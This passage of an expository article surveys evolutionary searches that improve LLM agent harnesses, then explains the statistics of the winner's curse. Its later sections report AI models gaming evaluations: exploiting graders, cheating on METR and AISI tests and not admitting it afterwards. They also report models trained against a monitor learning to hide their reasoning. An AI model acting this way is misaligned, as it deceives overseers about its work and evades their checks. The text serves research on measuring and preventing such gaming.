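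Most of the agents' new features were sensible conveniences. Later agents could view part of a file and replace particular lines, while the original could only view or overwrite whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one, which uses more computation per task.

Keeping weaker agents seems to have helped. When the software always chose the best agent as the parent, its final scores were 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench and 30.0 per cent on Polyglot. The full method scored 50.0 and 38.0 per cent on the same tasks. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. A version with no archive, which always edited the latest agent, made very little progress on SWE-bench. These results fit Lehman and Stanley's finding that a search can get stuck by pursuing its objective too directly.

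### Using the whole population

Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The View from Nowhere* that these searches waste information. Suggested improvements to an agent are usually based on its own record or those of a few other parents, although many other agents have tried the same tasks. In the paper's method, population-centred evolution, a language model compares the whole population's attempts at one task and uses the comparison to suggest a change.

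In one case, 10 of 17 agents had submitted no solution to a bug-fixing task. The comparison showed that raising the number of retries had not reliably helped. The underlying fault was that an agent could finish without checking whether it had produced a solution. The child's code checked for a solution and tried again if there was none.

Over ten generations of two children each, success rose from 52.0 to 72.1 per cent on SWE-bench and from 65.1 to 96.7 per cent on Polyglot. The SWE-bench run used 1.9 billion tokens, fewer than Xiaomi's model used in a single reinforcement-learning update.

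The lead over the previous method, in which small groups of parents share their records, is less certain. In the main Polyglot run, the new method's best agent solved all 60 tasks used in the search, and the older method's best solved 90 per cent. Yan and colleagues then tested the same two agents five more times. The new agent averaged 96 per cent and the older method's agent 92, so the lead fell from 10 points to 4. On SWE-bench, the lead was about 3 points in the search and 4 in the repeats. On 140 other SWE-bench tasks, the new agent solved 102 and the older method's agent 98, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

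Repeated runs of the older method on Polyglot also ended with scores from 82 to 90 per cent. That 8-point spread is as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's lead over its greedy version on the same benchmark, so a single run of each would be weak evidence that one is better.

### Evolving the tests and the search itself

All these searches use a fixed test, which is a problem if the agents outgrow it or no good test exists. The *Red Queen Gödel Machine*, by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), also evolves the evaluators. "Red Queen" refers to the idea that a species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

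In each stage of the search, one evaluator grades all the agents while the software tests other evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. If another evaluator does better on these examples, it replaces the current one at the end of the stage. The software then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, since scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. The fixed examples keep the agents and evaluators from evolving together towards work that only they rate highly.

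On DeepSWE, the programming test that Xiaomi also used, the coding agents' scores came from both the ordinary tests and an evolving code reviewer. The best agent solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. On Polyglot the gap was smaller, 71.7 per cent against 69.9, though the search with the evolving reviewer used fewer tokens.

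The method may be more useful where no automatic test exists. Iacob and colleagues evolved agents that write scientific papers, guided by reviewers that had learned from real acceptance decisions. A separate panel of AI judges accepted 40.5 per cent of the evolved agents' papers, compared with 21.8 per cent for the baseline. Acceptance by these judges is weaker evidence than passing a software test, because the judges may have the same biases as the reviewers.

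The rules of the search can also evolve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change how the software chooses parents or keeps its archive. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a single agent change both during the search. The agent requests a batch of trials, studies the results and decides whether to change anything. For example, if most trials have gone to descendants of one program that no longer improves, the agent can write a tool to measure this and then favour other branches. It can also undo a change that doesn't help. The official score and the total number of trials stay fixed.

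Organon beat its competitors on all ten optimisation problems in one set. Its average score was 20.5 per cent higher than that of EvoX, which can change only certain parts of its search. However, the limit on trials covers only candidate programs, not the computing the agent uses to study its results, so systems given the same number of trials may use different amounts of computing.

### What a fixed model cannot gain

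In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, evolution changes the agent's harness, which consists of its prompts, its tools and the code that decides what happens next, but leaves the model's weights unchanged. A better harness can stop an agent from submitting an empty answer or overwriting a file, but it can't add much to the model's understanding. The search therefore has little left to improve once the harness lets the model make full use of its abilities.

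On Polyglot, eighty rounds of evolution raised the score of the agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini to 30.7 per cent. The original agent scored 32.0 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.6 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so replacing the model helped more than the search did. On SWE-bench, however, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent with the same model, because the original harness had been limiting the model's performance.

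Another sign of a ceiling is that about 15 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in Yan and colleagues' searches were not solved by any agent in the population. This share was about the same for their new method and the older one. The new method mainly produced single agents that could solve more of the tasks the population could already solve collectively.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that agents could eventually rewrite their own training programs and so change the model. That would bring back the problem of cost. Giving each of 80 child agents a $2.6 million training run like Xiaomi's would cost over $200 million.

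### Evolution compared with more attempts

An evolutionary search tries the same tasks many times, and more attempts usually mean more successes even if nothing evolves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, therefore compares evolution with simpler ways of using the same budget on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents carry out by typing commands. Each task was allowed five attempts. The table gives average success rates for three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first column, the agents had no tests to check their work. In the second, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed its tests.

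| Use of the budget | No tests available | Any of five attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | – |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, evolving a shared harness did slightly worse than not evolving it. With tests, five attempts with the evolved harness solved fewer tasks than five with the original. A single attempt with the evolved harness succeeded 69.7 per cent of the time, only 2 percentage points more than with the original.

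Wang and colleagues also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after evolution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) cites these findings. Hu and Tang also report from their own experiments that most rewrites after the first do harm and that scores from the search overstate the gains.

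One reply is that a good harness can be reused, while repeated attempts are needed for every new task. Yan and colleagues' search used about 1,200 attempts. Making five attempts at each task instead of one adds four attempts per task, so the extra attempts would match the search's total after about 300 tasks. This comparison assumes that both methods work equally well, which is unclear because Yan and colleagues compared their method with another evolutionary search, not with repeated attempts.

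Wang and colleagues also ran their search for only five rounds. They point out that a command line and a simple prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that their models can solve at all. The models may therefore have had little to gain from a new harness.

Results on unfamiliar games were very different. In ARC-AGI-3, the player must work out the rules and goals of small visual games without instructions. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise the harness as it played, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that shows what has changed between two frames. Across five longer games, including NetHack, the average gain was about 11 per cent.

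These results show that changing the harness can help more than making further attempts when the task is unfamiliar and gives frequent feedback. They don't show that evolution produces a better general agent, because each harness was adapted to one game. The model also matters a great deal. The ARC-AGI-3 experiments built on a harness called VISTA, whose developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0.

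The budget for evolving a harness could also be spent on having the model reason for longer. On DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra without an evolved harness solved 68.8 per cent of the held-out tasks at low reasoning effort and 83.0 per cent at high effort. With the harness from the Red Queen search, it solved 82.1 and 85.7 per cent. The harness therefore added about 13 percentage points at low effort and fewer than 3 at high effort.

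### Other models and other tasks

Improvements sometimes carry over to models and tasks outside the search, but the amount varies widely:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
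| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| 60 SWE-bench tasks (Yan and colleagues) | 140 others | 50.0 | 72.9 |
| 60 Polyglot tasks (Yan and colleagues) | 165 others | 62.4 | 97.0 |
| 45 Terminal-Bench tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 34 others | 63.2 | 63.2 |

The first five rows come from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which suggests that the better editing tools are useful for programming in general. Zhang and colleagues also take the small Polyglot gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence of transfer between models, but the gain is about three more tasks out of 225.

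Yan and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss as overfitting. Most of their 140 other SWE-bench tasks come from Django, which also supplied more than half of the search tasks. But on a further set from 12 different projects, the evolved agent averaged 70.3 per cent, compared with 53.3 for the original. They also ran the evolved Polyglot harness with seven other models, and success rose by an average of 25.7 points. Those tests reused the search's 60 tasks, so they show transfer to new models but not to new tasks.

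The contrast with Terminal-Bench may come from the agents' starting points. Yan and colleagues used fairly small, cheap models with extended reasoning turned off, and the original harness allowed basic mistakes such as submitting nothing. Wang and colleagues used mostly stronger models at high reasoning effort. If so, evolved harnesses will be most useful for making cheap models more dependable.

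Nearly all of this transfer is from one kind of programming to another. Iacob and colleagues went a little further by having agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored the agents on how well the robot learned to walk, and the evolved agents were then asked to write rewards for jumping. Three of five runs produced a robot that could jump when the search had used only the original walking task, and all five did when it had also placed gradually larger obstacles in the robot's path.

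## Choosing the best of many by an imperfect score

The best agent in Yan and colleagues' Polyglot search solved all 60 of its tasks during the search, but averaged 96 per cent when they tested it again. Drops like this are normal, because a candidate that comes first out of many has usually been lucky as well as good. This effect is called the *winner's curse*, a name that comes from auctions, such as those for oil leases, where each company estimates how much oil a field holds and the one that overestimates most tends to win. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers ten companies that each bid what they believe the field is worth. If nine make random errors and the tenth knows the exact value, the tenth wins only about once in five hundred auctions.

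A high score can also mislead because the test rewards the wrong thing. The winner would then get the same high score again, so repeating the test wouldn't expose the problem.

### How far a search overstates its progress

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in a small evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote its own instructions. Its job was to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for, sort bank customers' messages by topic, or solve school mathematics problems. It started with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." Each generation had three steps:

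1. The model read its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions.
2. The software scored each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 tasks, which stayed the same from one generation to the next.
3. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher.

Hu and Tang planned the main study in writing beforehand. Each search ran for 20 generations, and they repeated it eight times for each combination of model, task and set size. They also scored the final instructions on 600 tasks that they had not used in the selection.

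With 16 selection tasks, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out score. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points higher. For example, on the bank messages with 16 tasks, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

A larger selection set sometimes produced better instructions as well as more accurate scores. In question sorting, the smaller of two models gained 24 points on the held-out tasks when it had 256 selection tasks, and 14 points when it had 16. In mathematics, the size of the set made no clear difference, and no version of the search gained more than about 3 points.

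In a separate set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out tasks and found that most rewrites after the first did harm. Depending on the model and the task, only 4 to 39 per cent of these later rewrites improved on the current instruction, and their average effect ranged from almost nothing to a loss of 13.5 points. This is probably because a bare one-sentence instruction is easy to improve but becomes easy to spoil once it is good.

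The scores also overstated progress when the search started from a good instruction. The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged over a few runs, for Hu and Tang's own loop and for GEPA, an existing program that evolves instructions.

| Search and task | 16 tasks: apparent gain | 16 tasks: real gain | 256 tasks: apparent gain | 256 tasks: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own loop, questions | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
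| Own loop, bank messages | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, questions | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

GEPA's real gains were no smaller with 16 tasks, perhaps because shorter tests let it try many more rewrites on the same budget. Searching with a small selection set can therefore be reasonable, even though the set's scores measure progress very poorly.

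Hu and Tang tested three rules that demand stronger evidence before replacing an instruction, and none did better over whole runs than keeping whichever instruction scored higher. The rules were a standard significance test, a rule that discounted each gain according to how rewrites had performed in earlier runs, and a rule that chose the winner on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 tasks, the discounting rule ended 2.1 points lower on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 points lower, though chance could explain both differences. The significance test lost 7 to 12 points in question sorting, because few real improvements are large enough to pass such a test with only 16 tasks.

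### The breeder's equation

The size of the winner's curse follows from a short calculation. Suppose the candidates in a generation differ in true ability with a standard deviation of s, and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of e. The *reliability* of the test is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

reliability = s² / (s² + e²)

If ability and error both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by the reliability:

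true gain = reliability × measured advantage

Animal breeders have long used this formula, known as the *breeder's equation*, replacing the reliability with the inherited share of the variation. If a farmer breeds from sheep that are 10 kilograms heavier than average, and 30 per cent of the variation in weight is inherited, the lambs should grow about 3 kilograms heavier than average.

The equation shows how a search can accept a harmful change. Suppose that rewrites differ in true quality by 5 points and that a test of 16 tasks has an error of 10 points, which gives a reliability of 0.2. The best of four rewrites will then score about 11.5 points above their average, but only 2.3 of those points are real. If the average rewrite is 5 points worse than the current instruction, the winner will appear 6.5 points better than the current instruction but actually be 2.7 points worse.

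These numbers are invented but realistic. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 tasks, between 1 and 51 per cent of the winner's measured lead over its generation was real. Using more tasks raises the reliability, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. With 256 tasks, the error in the example falls to 2.5 points and the reliability rises to 0.8.

### A million candidates or a billion

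A larger search also increases the true gain, but slowly. The upper tail of a bell curve thins out so fast that finding a candidate z standard deviations above the mean takes roughly e^(z²/2) tries, so the expected best of N candidates is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This formula is slightly too high even for large N. It gives 5.3 for a million candidates (the exact figure is 4.9) and 6.4 for a billion (the exact figure is 6.1).

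The measured advantage of the best candidate is this number multiplied by the spread of the scores, √(s² + e²). Multiplying again by the reliability gives a true gain of s × √reliability × the expected best. The last two columns of the table give that gain in units of s:

| Candidates | Expected best score, in standard deviations | True gain at reliability 0.2 | True gain at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
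| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Testing a billion candidates instead of a million takes a thousand times as much computing but increases the true gain by only about 25%. Raising the reliability of the score from 0.2 to 0.8 doubles the gain and takes sixteen times as many tasks per candidate. The best of a hundred candidates scored with a reliability of 0.8 is about as good as the best of a million scored with a reliability of 0.2.

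The same budget of 16 million tests can therefore give very different results. Testing a million candidates on 16 tasks each gives a true gain of 2.2, while testing 62,500 candidates on 256 tasks each gives about 3.8.

This calculation assumes that the quality of candidates follows a bell curve. If a few candidates are far better than a bell curve would predict, because a rare change gives them a whole new ability, a very large search is worth more than the table shows. Hu and Tang's rewrites had the opposite pattern, with occasional disasters and few great successes, but they were changes to a short instruction. Nobody knows what the distribution looks like for agents in a rich simulated world.

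### What repeated generations add

Evolution selects over many generations rather than once from a single batch, so its gains can add up. Suppose tests are perfect, offspring inherit everything, and each generation brings as much new variation as the one before. Twenty generations of four candidates each would then gain about 20 standard deviations, while the best of 80 candidates in one batch would be only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. This is a strong reply to anyone who cites the √(2 ln N) formula as proof that evolutionary search can't get far.

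However, the conditions are hard to meet. When Hu and Tang used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and started from one sentence, the first generation produced roughly all of the final gain. The model kept proposing changes, but few were useful, like late mutations in MacKay's model of evolution.

A search in this position can even produce worse versions over time. Suppose every new version is exactly one point worse than the current one, and each comparison has an independent error of 10 points. The highest-scoring of four new versions will appear better than the current one about 92 per cent of the time. If the search uses fresh tasks in every generation, it will lose about 18 points in twenty generations while recording a gain at every replacement. Testing more candidates makes this worse, because at least one is more likely to get a lucky score.

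Hu and Tang's main runs did not show a decline like this, perhaps partly because they reused the same tasks. When tasks are reused, the current instruction keeps a score that was raised by luck, and a challenger has to beat that score. This makes harmful replacements less likely, but it can also block small real improvements. With 16 tasks, the measured gains from later replacements were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model predicts for fresh tasks. They call the possible mechanism "lock-in", though their experiments did not isolate it as the cause.

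### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Testing the winner again removes the effect of luck, but an agent that exploits a flaw in its score will succeed every time, and its descendants will inherit the trick. The breeder's equation counts the trick as a reliable, heritable advantage, so it correctly predicts a rise in scores but no longer predicts a rise in ability. If half the lasting variation in scores comes from ability and half from exploiting a flaw, only half of the gain in score reflects greater ability, no matter how many tasks the test contains. If ability then becomes harder to improve, the exploit accounts for a growing share of the gain.

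*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In some cases, the score left out something the researchers took for granted. Karl Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Another team evolved a lens system that met its formal specification twice as well as earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

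In other cases, the fault was in the simulator. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got nearly perfect results suspiciously soon. The programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so it sometimes recorded the force as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. A group that searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents also exploited their physics engine.

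Changing the score often replaced one exploit with another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and some creatures scored nearly ten times as well by growing a long pole, toppling head first and swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

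A surprising score can be valid, though, and a researcher who discarded every result that looked too good would lose real discoveries. In one experiment, researchers asked for a six-legged robot that could walk without its feet touching the ground, and expected no solution. The search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, a program seemed too short to be correct, but it passed a test of every possible case.

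Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories don't show how often exploits occur. But they write that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

### Language models and their graders

Language-model agents can also game their scores, either by accident or by reasoning about the test. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22 per cent). In Terminal Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

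Models also cheat without being asked to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
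|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A search that used the raw score would in effect be using the figure in the last row.

Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, in which models may attack only certain targets. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1 per cent. Asking the models afterwards was little help, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

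The evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents cheat more. AISI found no clear trend. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though one developer's models were an exception in each. The review also cites a third study, in which more capable models cheated less. Rogero finds better support for the claim that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

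Training seems to matter at least as much as capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-V3, the model that reinforcement learning turned into R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6 per cent. A comparison of one pair of models is only suggestive, but the increase is what one would expect if training rewards successful cheating.

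*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of simulated environments for testing assistants, describes agents that learned during training to write increasingly complicated output, which confused the language model judging them. The developers added a check on style, which stopped the problem in later experiments.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that the score and the share of gamed answers can increase together, because the reward depends on how many answers the grader accepts, not on how many are right. Suppose a grader at first accepts 50 answers in a hundred, all of them correct. If it later accepts 70, but 25 of those are wrong answers that exploit the grader, the score has risen by 20 points while the number of correct answers has fallen from 50 to 45.

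### Why a stronger search finds more flaws

A larger search is more likely to include a candidate that exploits a given bug. If one candidate in a million does so, a search of a thousand candidates has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. A search of a million has a 63 per cent chance, and a search of a billion is practically certain to include one. Between a thousand candidates and a billion, the best score achieved without the bug rises only from 3.2 to 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the bug adds ten standard deviations to a score, the winner of the largest search will almost certainly be an agent that uses it.

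A bug can easily raise a score by that much. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolution strategy that played the Atari game Q\*bert and found a sequence of moves that made the game award points almost without end. This raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game was decades old, and even its original developers had not known about the bug.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether researchers can predict which flaw a model will exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the only grader. The graders they used wrongly accepted certain kinds of empty or irrelevant answer. For each kind, Lyu and colleagues calculated the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per update by multiplying the number of answers the model gives per update by the fraction that are of that kind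 and the fraction of those that the grader accepts.

In the main experiments, a flaw took over in 12 runs, and each time it was the flaw with the highest product. The flaw that the grader accepted most often took over in only six of them. The product includes the number of answers, so sampling more answers increases exposure to every flaw.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the bad answers in the model's earlier training, because the original model almost never gave them. Without this step, the model didn't exploit the grader at all in 300 updates. Each reward changes the model only slightly, so the planted answers took over only after the grader had wrongly rewarded them a few hundred times. An evolutionary search that copies its highest scorer has less protection, because one candidate that finds a flaw in the scoring can become the parent of the whole next generation.

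Task difficulty also matters, since gamed answers came to dominate in these experiments only on hard problems. When every legitimate attempt at a problem fails, a gamed answer may be the only one that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. This suggests that ambitious searches are at greater risk, because their tasks are hard by design.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary examples also does not show how reliable it will be when it guides a search. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring robots, warns that such accuracy overstates a grader's value in training, because a score that guides a search must not be wrong anywhere the search can reach. In Lyu and colleagues' results, one of two related graders was 98 per cent accurate on the model's normal answers and the other was 93 per cent accurate. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate grader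 in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

But a better grader often helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time. When a model was trained on its scores, those scores rose sharply, but the panel's assessment improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, and its assessment stayed close to the panel's throughout training.

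*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found a sharper contrast between faulty and strict graders by testing them with a fixed collection of bad answers. With a faulty grader, two tries were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials in mathematics and 98 of 100 in a tool-use task. No number of tries found an exploit with a strict grader. Because the collection was fixed, this does not rule out exploits that a search could invent.

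### Testing the winners again

Re-testing is the most effective way to correct for luck, and in a large search it takes little extra computing. In the earlier example, a million candidates are tested on 16 tasks each, with a reliability of 0.2. If the researchers then test the best thousand on 256 new tasks each and choose the winner by the new scores, they add 1.6 per cent to the number of tests and raise the true gain from 2.2 to about 4.0 standard deviations. The Darwin Gödel Machine reserves its longer tests for its strongest agents for a similar reason. Hu and Tang's confirmation rule did not help, but it had only four candidates to choose from and had to divide 16 tasks between choosing and confirming.

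The winner's second score will still be somewhat too high, because it was the best of a thousand. An unbiased estimate needs a third set of tasks that plays no part in the choice. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from the reported gain, using about a tenth of the resources the search required. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that is still as large as many of the gains, so measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred tasks. Researchers also can't keep reusing the third set, because if they run another search whenever the result disappoints them, those tasks become part of the selection process.

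Using new tasks in every generation keeps a lucky score from lasting. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with only three runs, and it did not increase the final gain. New tasks also don't help against an exploit if the scoring rule or the simulator stays the same, because falling over will still be scored as walking on any stretch of flat ground.

### Several judges and other worlds

A search can average the scores of several evaluators, which reduces their separate errors but not the errors they share. In Arbuzov's calculation, judges rank 20 equally good models. One judge overstates the winner's quality by 2.09 units on the log-odds scale, and ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce that to 0.66. If the judges' tastes have a correlation of 0.9, ten of them reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.89. Language models trained on similar data are likely to share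 many errors, so a panel of them may reduce the overstatement much less than the same number of independent judges would.

Researchers can also look for flaws in the grader before the search exploits them. Zeng and colleagues had one language model repeatedly attack a grader while another repaired it, and moved the grading to a separate computer environment that the agent could not alter. They then asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat on 102 tasks. Its success rate at cheating fell from 70 to 12 per cent, while its success at doing the tasks honestly hardly changed. When the model could read the grader's code, it still cheated successfully in 63 per cent of attempts, down from 99. The Red Queen search's evolving evaluators can also keep improving the grader, but they too depend on a supply of examples with known answers.

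Any grader will miss some exploits, so the best check is to test the results in a different environment. A bug in one physics engine is unlikely to exist in another written by different people, and tall creatures that score well by falling over would do badly if they had to travel a kilometre. But two simulators may leave out the same feature of reality, such as the way cloth folds, and only real trials would reveal that.

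The check also loses its value once it becomes part of the selection. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to stop a population from evolving faster reproduction. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing there. When he made the inputs match those in the main environment, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up reproduction, so many passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast each lineage reproduced in the main environment.

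Monitoring a language model's written reasoning has the same weakness. Rogero reports that monitors help developers notice cheating, but training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning while still cheating. Developers can use the monitor to decide when to stop a search and repair the score, but if they use it to decide which agents to keep, they will also select cheating agents that it misses.
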